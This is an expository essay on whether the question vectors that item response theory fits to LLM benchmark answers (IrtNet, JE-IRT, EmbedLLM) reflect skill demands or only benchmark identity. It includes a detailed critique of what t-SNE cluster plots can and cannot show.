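# Whether learned question dimensions measure the skills a benchmark tests

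## How question vectors are learned from models' answers

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict whether a test-taker will answer a question correctly, given the test-taker's ability and properties of the question. Psychologists developed it for human exams. AI researchers now apply it to large language models, treating each language model as a test-taker and a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, as the exam.

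The more elaborate versions of the theory give each question a vector, or list of numbers. Several research groups interpret this vector as showing which abilities the question demands, but it may mostly reflect which benchmark the question came from. Judging between these interpretations requires knowing what the vector is learned from. In the simplest case, it is learned only from a table of models' right and wrong answers.

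### One number for ability

The table is the response matrix. It has a row for each language model and a column for each question, with a 1 where the model answered correctly and a 0 where it did not. The standard one-dimensional formula for such a table, the two-parameter logistic model, is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here P is the probability that a given language model answers a given question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) = 0.5, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Discrimination sets how steeply the probability rises with ability around that point. With a = 0.5, a model one unit below the difficulty succeeds with probability 0.38 and a model one unit above it with probability 0.62. With a = 3, these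 probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95, so the question separates the two models much more reliably.

Nobody observes θ, a or b, so a fitting program has to estimate them. It starts from arbitrary values, computes P for every cell of the matrix, and then adjusts the values to make the recorded 1s and 0s as probable as possible. The usual measure of misfit, cross-entropy, adds −log P for each 1 and −log(1 − P) for each 0. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 if the model was right and 2.30 if it was wrong. The program does not use the subject of the question, so a question on cell biology and a question on divorce law with identical columns of 1s and 0s would get the same difficulty and discrimination.

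As long as the discrimination a is positive, the formula gives the abler model a better chance on every question, so it allows only one ranking of the models. Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JE-IRT* by fitting the formula to 3,000 benchmark questions while letting a take any sign. Many questions had a discrimination at or below zero, which means the supposedly weaker models did as well on them as the stronger ones, or better. For 1,275 of the questions, the fitted curve predicted that nearly all the language models would succeed or nearly all would fail, but the models were actually unanimous on only 80.

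They also report that models with lower overall accuracy regularly solve questions that more accurate models miss, and they count this as independent proof against a single ranking. This is weaker evidence than they claim, because the formula gives probabilities. Even if models differ in only one ability, a model with a 0.4 chance of solving a question will sometimes succeed where a model with a 0.6 chance fails. The poor fit of the curves is the better reason to try more than one dimension.

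### Several numbers for ability

The multidimensional formula replaces the single ability with a list:

P = σ(α·θ − β)

Now θ is the ability vector, a list of numbers representing a model's estimated abilities, and α is the question's discrimination vector, a list of the same length. The dot product α·θ multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. Each position in the lists is a latent dimension, an unobserved axis, estimated from data, along which models differ. β is a single number, and a larger β makes the question harder for every model. It corresponds to the product ab in the earlier expression a(θ − b) = aθ − ab, rather than to b alone.

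Suppose two language models have ability vectors θ_A = (2, 0) and θ_B = (0, 2), and a question has α = (1.5, 0.2) and β = 1. For model A, the dot product is 1.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 3. Subtracting β leaves 2, and σ(2) gives a probability of about 0.88. For model B, the dot product is 0.4, which leaves −0.6 and a probability of about 0.35. A second question with α = (0.2, 1.5) and the same β would swap the two probabilities, so neither model is better overall.

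Suppose A had extra training in mathematics and B had extra training in medicine. It is then natural to call the first dimension "mathematics" and the second "medicine", and to read (1.5, 0.2) as meaning that the question requires a lot of mathematics and hardly any medicine. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compact Representations of LLM Abilities via Item Response Theory*, interpret the vectors their network IrtNet produces this way. They say a higher value in a dimension of α means that proficiency in that dimension is more critical for a correct answer.

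The formula describes how success varies with estimated ability. Raising a model's first ability by one unit multiplies its odds of success on the question by e^1.5, or about 4.5, while raising the second by one unit multiplies them by about 1.2. These figures don't establish what the question requires, because the dot product lets one ability make up for the lack of another (psychometricians call this compensatory). A model with θ = (0, 15) would also reach a dot product of 3, and so have the same 0.88 chance of success as A, with none of the first ability. The dimensions also have no names, and one can rotate or stretch the axes without changing any prediction. Both "demand" and "mathematics" are therefore interpretations of α.

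### Fitted freely, or computed from the text

Researchers obtain question vectors in two quite different ways, and the difference matters a good deal for what the vectors can be evidence of.

A free fit treats every α and every β as a separate unknown and estimates them from the response matrix alone. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) does this for 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, answered by 65 language models. Its formula has one general ability that counts in every question, plus further abilities that each question weights by its own vector. Once the question parameters have been estimated, the program can estimate a newly released model's abilities from its answers to a few questions. After 16 answers, it predicts the model's average scores on 112 tasks the model has not attempted, with a mean error of less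 than 7 percent. This works because other models had already answered the questions in those tasks. A question that no model has answered has no column in the matrix, so a free fit cannot give it a vector.

A free fit also has very little data for each question. With 128 dimensions, each question has 129 numbers to set, and if 112 models have answered it, there are only 112 right-or-wrong marks to set them from. To measure how much memorising this allows, Yao and colleagues tested the formulas on the same answers used to train them. The 128-dimensional version got 92.0 percent right, against 81.6 percent for the one-dimensional two-parameter formula. The gap shows how flexible the longer vectors are, but it can't show that the extra dimensions correspond to real abilities, because a flexible enough formula will also reproduce chance patterns in the answers.

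The other way starts from the question's wording. A text encoder, which is a pretrained network, turns the text into a vector without using any answers. Chen and colleagues use an encoder that produces 768 numbers per question. A second, trainable network, the converter, turns these into α and β. The fitting program adjusts the converter and the ability vectors by the same cross-entropy rule as before, but leaves the encoder fixed. The answers to a question therefore affect its vector only through the converter, which all the questions share.

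The converter can give a new question a vector as soon as someone types it in. But the vectors now depend on the questions' wording as well as on models' answers, which makes them harder to interpret. Two questions with similar wording start out with similar vectors, which are likely to stay close unless the answers push them apart during training. This is only a tendency. Yao and colleagues point out that a large enough converter could reproduce any set of freely fitted vectors on the questions it was trained on, and when they let theirs memorise its data, it reproduced up to 97.4 percent of the answers. For new questions, though, the converter can use only the wording.

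Their own system, JE-IRT, belongs to this text-based family and has an especially simple geometry. It gives each language model a vector E_M and each question a vector E_Q in the same space, and defines

P = σ( (E_Q·E_M)/‖E_Q‖ − ‖E_Q‖ )

where ‖E_Q‖ is the length of the question vector. The first term is the projection of the model vector on the question's direction, that is, how far the model vector reaches along the line on which the question vector lies. This is the model's ability for that particular question. The second term is the difficulty. A question's direction thus fixes which mixture of abilities counts, and its length fixes how much of the mixture a model needs for an even chance.

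This is the multidimensional formula with α scaled to length 1 and β equal to ‖E_Q‖. If the question in the example above keeps its direction and has length 1, its α becomes roughly (0.99, 0.13), and models A and B succeed with probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.32. If the question vector doubles in length, the probabilities fall to about 0.50 and 0.15. Yao and colleagues chose this restriction because, without it, a long α magnifies every difference in ability, and one can no longer compare angles between questions on equal terms. The restriction also makes the formula less expressive, because all questions must have the same overall discrimination and no difficulty can fall below zero.

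### The EmbedLLM data

The main studies of question vectors in language models, including JE-IRT and IrtNet, use the same response matrix. Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled it in *EmbedLLM* to learn vectors for language models, chiefly so that a program could route each query to a model likely to answer it well. They ran 112 openly available models, some general and some specialised, on questions from ten benchmarks (36,054 by their count) and recorded whether each model answered each question correctly. Chen and colleagues merged a model's multiple answers to the same question by majority vote and work with 35,673 questions, which makes a matrix of almost four million cells. They use 29,673 questions for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

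Three of the ten benchmarks consist of math word problems. GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), contains grade-school problems written by people, which take two to eight steps of arithmetic and have a number as the answer. ASDiv contains similar problems that take fewer steps on average. *MathQA* (Amini, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) annotates word problems from an older collection with the sequence of operations that solves each one.

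Three other benchmarks are closer to professional or university examinations. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. MMLU's test set has 14,079 questions, which would be about two-fifths of the whole matrix. MedMCQA has multiple-choice questions from many branches of medicine. GPQA has graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer with a web search.

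The remaining four have less to do with schooling. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) contains expert-written questions in which the reader has to draw a deduction from a passage. Each question in *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) states a physical goal and two ways to reach it, such as making an outdoor pillow by blowing into a tin can or a trash bag. *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) describes everyday scenes, such as Alex spilling food all over the floor, and gives three options for what someone felt, intended or will do next. The questions in TruthfulQA invite a common falsehood as the answer.

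The answers on two of these benchmarks, ASDiv and Social IQA, look odd. Yao and colleagues reported an average accuracy of about 4 percent on ASDiv. Chen and colleagues found nearly uniform scores of around 0.3 on Social IQA, about what guessing among three options would give, and they left both benchmarks out of one experiment as possible noise. The ASDiv figure is very unlikely to reflect arithmetic ability. GSM8K problems are longer, yet Chen and colleagues got 89.3 percent of them right by sending each one to a well-chosen model from the same pool. The same method got 66.7 percent on ASDiv, so at least a few of the models must do far better than the average. A plausible explanation is that most models failed to give their answers in a form the scoring program accepted. If so, a latent dimension fitted to the ASDiv answers might well separate models by whether they print a number in an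 accepted form, and it would be wrong to label that dimension "arithmetic".

The 112 models are also old. All date from before 2025, and they include Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Code Llama. Yao and colleagues later added six more recent models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, by fitting a vector for each one while keeping the question vectors fixed. With the better of their two encoders, this correctly predicted 75.4 percent of the new models' answers, so the question vectors carry over to some extent. But a question informs the fit only if some models get it right and others get it wrong. If every model gets it right, any α will fit as long as β is low enough, and with much stronger models this would happen for many more questions.

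### Benchmark identity and skill demand

A column of the response matrix can differ from other columns because its question requires a different skill or because it comes from a different benchmark. Skill demand is what a test-taker must be able to do to answer the question correctly. Benchmark identity is whatever marks the question as coming from a particular benchmark, such as its topic, wording, answer format and scoring rule. The two often go together, as one would expect when people build a benchmark to test a skill, but a benchmark can also contain questions that require different skills, or test the same skill as another benchmark.

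Yao and colleagues reproduce two questions from MMLU's virology section that share a topic, a scoring method and a layout with four lettered options, but require different skills. One asks how many human polyomaviruses are known, with the options 100, 1, 10 and "unknown". It requires recall but no calculation. The other gives figures for a city of 250,000 and asks for the prevalence of a disease, with four fractions as options. (The printed wording is garbled and seems to have lost the number of cases.) The test-taker has to pick out the right count and divide it by the population.

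The virology question about prevalence can be compared with a GSM8K problem that uses a similar skill. In the example that Cobbe and colleagues print, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the solver has to find how many each person eats. Both questions require taking the relevant quantities from a short description and dividing one by the other, which for the cookies means dividing 96 by 16 to get six each. The cookie problem needs two multiplications first, and the virology question requires knowing what prevalence means. Whether two questions share a skill depends on how finely one divides skills, but the core operation here is the same, even though one question is about disease and the other about baking. The answer formats also differ. A GSM8K solution is written out and ends in a number, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues score MMLU by checking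 to which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability.

The answer format can change which models succeed. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with six billion parameters to solve GSM8K problems, and it got 20.6 percent right when it wrote out its steps. When they trained it to give the final answer directly, it got only 5.2 percent of the same problems right.

A broad benchmark's name is also a poor guide to skill. Hendrycks and colleagues report that GPT-3, an early large language model, scored 69 percent on MMLU's questions about US foreign policy but 26 percent on college chemistry, where guessing would give 25 percent. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were scientific or technical subjects that rely on mathematics or calculation.

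## The argument that clusters of question vectors reveal skills

Chen and colleagues make the most direct case for treating question vectors as skill demands. They plotted the discrimination vectors that IrtNet produces and found that the questions cluster by benchmark. As further support, they report that IrtNet's difficulty numbers follow the average scores on each benchmark and that its predictions help to pick a good model for a question. How much the plot can show depends on how IrtNet computes the vectors.

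### From a question's text to its vector

IrtNet's text encoder is all-mpnet-base-v2, and its trainable converter begins with a mixture-of-experts layer. This layer contains 40 small networks, the experts, each of which transforms the encoder's 768 numbers in its own way, and one further expert that always counts in full. If v is the encoder's vector, the output of the layer is

h = S(v) + w₁E₁(v) + … + w₄₀E₄₀(v)

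where S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₄₀ are the others, and the weights w set how much each of them contributes. Many such layers run only a few experts per input to save computation, but IrtNet runs all of them. Two separate linear layers, which only take weighted sums of the entries of h, then produce α and β. Both α and each language model's ability vector θ have 232 entries, and they enter the multidimensional formula σ(α·θ − β).

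The experts do help. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with an ordinary network with the same number of parameters, the share of answers predicted correctly fell from 72.2 to 71.3 percent, and routing accuracy fell from 67.4 to 64.0 percent. The fitting program never receives the benchmark a question came from, but Chen and colleagues set the number of experts to four times the number of benchmarks, which was ten.

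### The steps from the plot to skills

Chen and colleagues plotted the discrimination vectors of the test questions with t-SNE, a method that shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. Questions from the same benchmark landed near each other. They take the "spontaneous emergence" of these clusters to demonstrate that α "has successfully captured the unique demands of different query types". They also interpret individual dimensions of α as demands.

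They don't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need these:

1. The discrimination vectors form real clusters in the full 232-dimensional space.
2. The clusters match the benchmarks.
3. Training used no benchmark labels, so IrtNet learned the match from the models' answers.
4. Benchmarks demand different skills.
5. Therefore the vectors encode skill demands, and each dimension of α encodes the demand for one ability.

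The match in the picture, the absence of labels and the differences in skill between benchmarks are facts. The other claims are inferences: that the clusters exist in the full space, that the match came from the answers, and that skills explain the match.

The inference from the t-SNE plot to the full space is probably the safest of these, though t-SNE can distort distances. Counting how many of each question's nearest neighbours among the 232-number vectors come from other benchmarks would settle whether it holds. If most do, the clusters the argument relies on don't exist.

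The claim that IrtNet learned the match from answers is much weaker. The program does adjust the network only to fit right and wrong answers, but it could produce groups without labels and without learning them from answers if they were already present in its input, the text of the questions. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, examined the untouched output of another text encoder on seven benchmarks. They found that 95.5 percent of a question's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own benchmark, compared with about 30 percent expected from random selection. If a plot of the raw 768-number vectors showed the same groups as the plot of α, the groups would be no evidence that IrtNet had learned anything about demands.

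The models' answers also may not determine everything the plot shows, because IrtNet has 232 dimensions but only 112 language models to fit. The 112 ability vectors span at most 112 dimensions, so α can change in at least 120 independent directions without altering any prediction. The network computes α's position along those directions from the question's text. Since t-SNE uses all 232 dimensions, some of the separation on the plot could come from directions that don't affect any prediction.

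Even if the match did come from the answers, it would not be enough to show that the clusters reflect skills, because benchmarks differ in format and scoring as well as in the skills they demand. ASDiv and GSM8K both consist of arithmetic word problems, but the 112 models average 4 percent on ASDiv and 42 percent on GSM8K. Any network that fits these answers has to treat the two sets of questions differently. If the low ASDiv scores reflect answer format, as seems likely, IrtNet could have learned to separate the two benchmarks from the answers alone without learning anything about arithmetic.

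A very close match between clusters and benchmarks should worry anyone who thinks the clusters reveal skills. Some MMLU questions need only recall and others need a calculation, so vectors that tracked skills should place the calculation questions near the math benchmarks. If those questions stayed with the rest of MMLU, that would be strong evidence against the skill interpretation. Finding them near the math benchmarks would support it, especially if the raw text vectors had not already put them there.

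The plot cannot show that a single dimension measures a skill, because it depends on distances between whole vectors. Rotating the axes gives every question new values in each dimension but leaves those distances unchanged, so the same clusters are compatible with infinitely many sets of coordinates. Even if the clusters correspond to skills, the plot gives no reason to call the seventh number in α "medical knowledge".

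Chen and colleagues also measured the distances between the ability vectors θ of language models, grouping the models by family, such as Llama or Gemma, and by specialisation, such as code or mathematics. In every group, models lay closer to each other on average than to models outside it. Zhuang and colleagues had earlier found the same for EmbedLLM's vectors, using three specialisations and three model sizes. The result for code and mathematics models is what one would expect if θ reflected skills. But models from the same family may share training data and formatting habits as well as abilities, so closeness alone can't establish that θ reflects skills.

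### What the difficulty correlation supports

For their other piece of interpretability evidence, Chen and colleagues compared the 112 models' average accuracy on each benchmark with the average β that IrtNet gave its questions. The correlation was −0.9721, where −1 would mean that the averages lie exactly on a downward-sloping line. They call this compelling evidence that β is a valid and reliable measure of how hard the questions are.

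The table gives their ten pairs of averages. The last column is σ(−β), the accuracy that β would imply if the term α·θ were zero.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Average β | Accuracy implied by β alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 0.04 | 1.69 | 0.16 |
| GPQA | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| LogiQA | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| MathQA | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Social IQA | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
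| MedMCQA | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| MMLU | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.52 |
| PIQA | 0.78 | −0.78 | 0.69 |

The relationship holds at the level of benchmarks. It doesn't depend on the odd ASDiv scores, since the correlation is about −0.998 without that benchmark. The formula didn't guarantee it either, because the fitting program could have put more of the difficulty into α·θ and less into β.

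IrtNet's discrimination vector carries part of a benchmark's overall difficulty, along with whatever it carries about different abilities. For a model with α·θ = 0, the average β on ASDiv implies a 16 percent chance of success, four times the recorded accuracy. If IrtNet's predictions even roughly match the recorded accuracies, α·θ must lower the chance of success for most models on ASDiv and generally raise it on PIQA. Two benchmarks could therefore end up in different clusters partly because one is harder for nearly every model.

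The correlation does not show whether β is accurate for any single question. It would still be −0.9721 if IrtNet gave every question in a benchmark that benchmark's current average β, or if someone shuffled the β values at random among the questions of each benchmark. A network could pass this test by identifying the benchmark and using its average score, without distinguishing an easy MMLU question from a hard one. Comparing each test question's β with the share of models that missed it, within a single benchmark, would be more informative.

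The results of that comparison would call for some caution. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated response matrices with known question parameters under 18,000 conditions and checked how well four estimation tools recovered them. The tools that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable results for individual questions when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. IrtNet, which was not among the four, has data from 112 models. It can also use information from similarly worded questions, which may make its estimates more stable but may also make a question's β too similar to theirs.

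"Difficulty" also has a narrow meaning here, because β tracks how often these models received no credit under this scoring program, not how much skill a question takes. ASDiv has by far the highest average β, more than twice that of GPQA, whose questions are at graduate level. Yet ASDiv consists of 2,305 problems of the types taught in elementary school (Miao, Liang and Su, 2021, *A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers*). The calculation also does not use α, so even a perfect correlation would not help to name one of α's dimensions.

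### Useful without a name

The best defence of the vectors is that an engineer can use them without knowing what any dimension stands for. IrtNet routes a question by computing every available model's chance of success and sending the question to the model with the highest chance, and neither step requires interpreting the dimensions.

By that standard, IrtNet does well in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The models it chose answered 67.4 percent of test questions correctly, compared with 60.2 percent for EmbedLLM's choices and 62.1 percent for those of Avengers-Pro, a router that groups similar questions and looks up which model did best on each group. After training on only 1,000 questions, IrtNet also correctly predicted 69.9 percent of the models' answers to new questions, compared with 60.8 percent for EmbedLLM.

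These margins may overstate IrtNet's advantage. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned 21 routing methods and tested them on several datasets, including EmbedLLM's. On that dataset, the EmbedLLM router scored 66.05 percent and Avengers-Pro 66.66. A plain nearest-neighbour router, which picks the model that did best on the most similar training questions, scored 67.16. They did not test IrtNet and may have prepared the data differently, so its 67.4 percent isn't directly comparable with their figures. But its seven-point lead over EmbedLLM probably depends a good deal on how well each team tuned that baseline. Zhuang and colleagues reported that EmbedLLM correctly predicted 74.1 percent of answers. Chen and colleagues, who merged repeated answers to the same question, measured 70.6 percent for EmbedLLM and 72.2 for IrtNet. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which shares several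 authors with the IrtNet paper, also found that most routing methods perform about equally well under a common evaluation.

ASDiv contributes a surprising amount to IrtNet's lead, given that its problems make up only about 6 percent of the data. On these problems, IrtNet's choices were right 66.7 percent of the time, against 34.9 percent for EmbedLLM and 12.1 percent for Avengers-Pro. These gaps are enough to account for about two of the seven points that separate IrtNet from EmbedLLM, and for roughly two thirds of its lead over Avengers-Pro. If the problem with ASDiv is the answer format, IrtNet gained these points by choosing the few models whose answers the scoring program accepts. That is of some use to anyone whose application uses the same scoring program, but it is little evidence that IrtNet recognises when a question requires arithmetic.

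A router can perform well using only the type of question. Torti and colleagues tested a router that looks up the question's benchmark and returns the model with the best record on it. On questions from familiar benchmarks, it was competitive with much more elaborate methods. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) measured a similar effect with 14 models and 294 questions of seven types. A perfect router would have answered 31 more questions correctly than the best single model. Choosing one model per task type recovered 19 of the 31, or 61 percent. This estimate is favourable because the paper used the same answers to pick the models and to score them. Good routing is therefore expected whether the vectors encode skills or little more than which benchmark a question came from.

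## What a t-SNE plot can and cannot show

The case for reading IrtNet's vectors as skill demands starts from a plot that Chen and colleagues made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced this method in 2008, and it is now perhaps the most popular way to draw high-dimensional data. Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE draws sufficiently well-separated clusters as separate islands. The argument for skills relies on the converse, which is false, because islands can appear on the plot even when the vectors do not form well-separated clusters.

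### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE first turns the distances between vectors into neighbour probabilities. If d_ij is the distance between the vectors of questions i and j, the probability of j as a neighbour of i is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where the sum runs over every question k other than i. The bandwidth σ_i sets how fast the probability falls with distance. Suppose there are only three other questions, at squared distances of 1, 1 and 9 from question i. With σ_i = 1, the two near ones get a probability of about 0.5 each and the far one about 0.01.

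The user sets one number for the whole plot, the perplexity, which works as an effective number of neighbours (formally, the exponential of the entropy of the probabilities). A question with equal probabilities for ten neighbours and zero for the rest has a perplexity of 10, and the question in the example has a perplexity of about 2.1. For each question, the program searches for the bandwidth that gives the chosen perplexity, so a question in a sparse region gets a wide bandwidth and one in a crowded region gets a narrow one. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of questions to give each pair a single value, p_ij.

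In the plane, t-SNE measures similarity with a different curve. If r_ij is the distance between two points on the plot, then

q_ij = (1 + r_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + r_kl²)⁻¹

with the sum taken over all pairs. This curve has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls off much more slowly than the Gaussian curve used for the vectors. Leaving aside the normalising sums, two vectors at distance 1 have a Gaussian similarity of 0.61, which the plot matches at a distance of 0.8. Two vectors at distance 3 have a similarity of 0.011, and to match that the plot has to put them 9.4 apart. A ratio of three to one has become a ratio of nearly twelve to one, so some widening of the gaps is built into the method.

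Finally, the program moves the points to make the q values resemble the p values. It starts from an arrangement that is often random and takes small steps to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij). The divergence is large when close neighbours end up far apart, and much less sensitive to distant questions that end up close together. In the first phase, called early exaggeration, the program multiplies every p_ij by a constant, commonly 12, which pulls neighbours into tight groups that can still move as units.

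### The guarantee for separated clusters

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that t-SNE with early exaggeration makes every cluster visible with high probability under three conditions. A cluster is visible if any two of its points lie at most half as far from each other in the plot as from any point outside the cluster. In the original data, the distances within each cluster must concentrate around a single value, squared distances between clusters must exceed those within them by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points, and every cluster must be at least a tenth of the average cluster size.

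t-SNE can separate clusters even when the distance between their centres is much smaller than their radius. Round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions have a radius of about d^(1/2), but centres about d^(1/4) apart are enough, up to constants and logarithms. In IrtNet's 232 dimensions, these figures are roughly 15 and 4.

In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) showed that each cluster shrinks exponentially fast during early exaggeration, but gave only a heuristic argument that different clusters stay apart. They also found that t-SNE in this phase behaves like spectral clustering, a standard method that groups points by analysing a matrix of their similarities. They therefore warn against using the two methods to verify each other.

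These theorems cover the opening phase, mostly with a much larger exaggeration factor than people use. Linderman and Steinerberger show that the usual settings meet their conditions up to about 20,000 points, and IrtNet's 3,000 test questions are within that limit. But the usual program runs for hundreds of steps after the exaggeration ends, and Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, found in simulations that the plot changes significantly during those steps. They also proved that for a large random sample from a high-dimensional sphere, with equal bandwidths, the arrangement with the lowest possible divergence puts nearly all the points in a tiny ball. A useful plot may therefore sometimes exist only because the program stopped at an arrangement with higher divergence.

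### Identical plots from strong and weak clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed why the converse of the guarantee fails. The reason fits in one line. Add a constant C to every squared distance, and each term in the neighbour probabilities becomes

exp(−(d_ij² + C) / 2σ_i²) = exp(−C / 2σ_i²) · exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σ_i²) is the same for every j, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. This holds at any bandwidth, so the search for the σ_i that gives the chosen perplexity also returns the same value. Every p_ij is therefore unchanged, and the program draws the same plot if it begins from the same starting arrangement.

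The silhouette score, by contrast, does change. For a single point it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the mean distance to the other points of its own cluster and b the mean distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. Suppose that the squared distance is 1 between any two questions in the same cluster and 9 between any two in different clusters. Then a = 1, b = 3 and the silhouette is 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance has these effects:

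| | Before | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 109 |
| Distances | 1 and 3 | 10.05 and 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Questions whose nearest neighbours share their cluster | all | all |
| t-SNE plot | two or more islands | the same islands |

One way to picture the change is to give each question its own extra dimension and move it √50 along that dimension. This adds 50 + 50 to the squared distance between any two questions. The clusters are still there, but their share of the squared distance between two questions from different clusters falls from eight ninths to about 7 percent. The rest comes from peculiarities of the individual questions. If α looked like this, a question's benchmark, or whatever skill goes with that benchmark, would explain very little of what α records about the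 question.

By the general theorem, for any data set and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is a second data set with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity but an average silhouette ε times as large. Bergam and colleagues built such a counterpart for measurements of 2,638 single cells. Its plot is essentially indistinguishable from the original's, although its clusters are far less separated.

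The theorem doesn't apply exactly to IrtNet, because giving each of 3,000 questions its own direction can take up to 2,999 dimensions and α has only 232. Random scatter in all 232 dimensions has roughly the same effect, but the squared distances within a cluster then vary by about 9 percent of their average. If scatter raised the squared distances from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109, they would vary by about 9, which is more than the gap of 8, and the islands would probably blur. If it raised them to only 11 and 19, they would vary by about 1, and the islands should survive even though the silhouette falls from 0.67 to 0.24. So a t-SNE plot of 232-number vectors can make clusters look much more separate than they are, but only up to a certain amount of scatter.

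Some of the plot's evidence still holds under the theorem. Adding a constant doesn't change which questions are nearest to which, so the impostor has the same neighbours as the original. Linderman and Steinerberger define a cluster by its neighbour probabilities, and by their definition both data sets are equally clustered. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the constant may be useful, since it can filter out high-dimensional noise. However, a reader can't infer from the islands how strong the clusters are.

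### Small changes and outliers

The same cancellation makes t-SNE unstable on some data. Adding a large enough constant to every squared distance in a data set makes the distances nearly equal in relative terms without changing the plot. Any two plots t-SNE can produce, however different, could therefore have come from two data sets whose squared distances agree pair by pair to within 1 percent, or any smaller margin. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this by making tiny adjustments to 200 equidistant points, which produced very different plots. This can matter in practice because points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant.

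A t-SNE plot that shows no clusters also doesn't prove that the data has none, because a single added point can be enough to hide them. In one experiment, 400 points formed two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE plotted them as two islands. When one point was added at the overall mean, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the islands disappeared. With 2,225 BBC news articles, turned into vectors by a text encoder, it took 220 added points to halve the silhouette score of the five topics on the plot.

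t-SNE tends to hide outliers because each point's neighbour probabilities sum to 1 however remote it is, so even a very distant point has neighbours that attract it. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for a large data set, the gap between one point and the rest in any plot t-SNE can converge to is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest are less than one unit across). In practice the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2. They also compared t-SNE with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance, on financial records of 5,050 users, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart, whereas t-SNE mixed them in with the others. A benchmark question that required something no other question does, or that had a wrong answer key, could likewise look like an ordinary member of a cluster.

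### Axes, gaps, sizes and colours

The axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning. The divergence that t-SNE minimizes depends only on the distances between the plotted points, so rotating the plot does not change the fit. A question's horizontal position on a plot of discrimination vectors is therefore not its value on any entry of α. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review with practical guidelines, recommends leaving out the tick marks and perhaps the axis labels too.

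The distances between clusters on a t-SNE plot are almost as hard to interpret. De Bodt and colleagues warn that they don't indicate the distances in the original space. They plotted the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations and note that a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster rather than between two. Something similar could happen to the virology question that asks for a prevalence. Even if its vector lay halfway between the recall questions of MMLU and the arithmetic of GSM8K, t-SNE might well place it inside one of those clusters, which would suggest that it needs only one kind of skill.

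Yao and colleagues avoided t-SNE for JE-IRT's question vectors because it emphasises local clusters and distorts the global geometry, and they wanted to see how widely the questions' directions spread. They scaled every vector to length 1 and used kernel PCA, computing the cosine of the angle between each pair of questions and finding the two axes that preserve most of the variation in those cosines. MMLU had the widest spread of the ten benchmarks, and PIQA pointed away from most of the others. They did use t-SNE for the language models' vectors, because their variance is spread over so many directions that two principal components would miss most of it. A kernel PCA plot can also miss structure, because groups that overlap on the first two axes may separate on later ones.

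Their cosines also suggest how much a gap might conceal. With the text encoder that IrtNet also uses, LogiQA questions have an average cosine of 0.97 with LogiQA's own mean direction. But that mean direction also has a cosine of 0.97 with the mean of all the other benchmarks combined. For PIQA, the corresponding figures are 0.92 and 0.17. PIQA stands well apart from the rest, while LogiQA is barely offset from them, yet t-SNE could draw both as equally distinct islands. (A small offset of the mean doesn't prove that LogiQA's questions are mixed with others, since clouds with close centres can still be separable in many dimensions.)

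The size of an island is a poor guide to how varied its questions are. t-SNE gives each question its own bandwidth, so it can draw a tight cluster and a loose one at about the same size. An island may also be large simply because it contains many questions, as MMLU's would.

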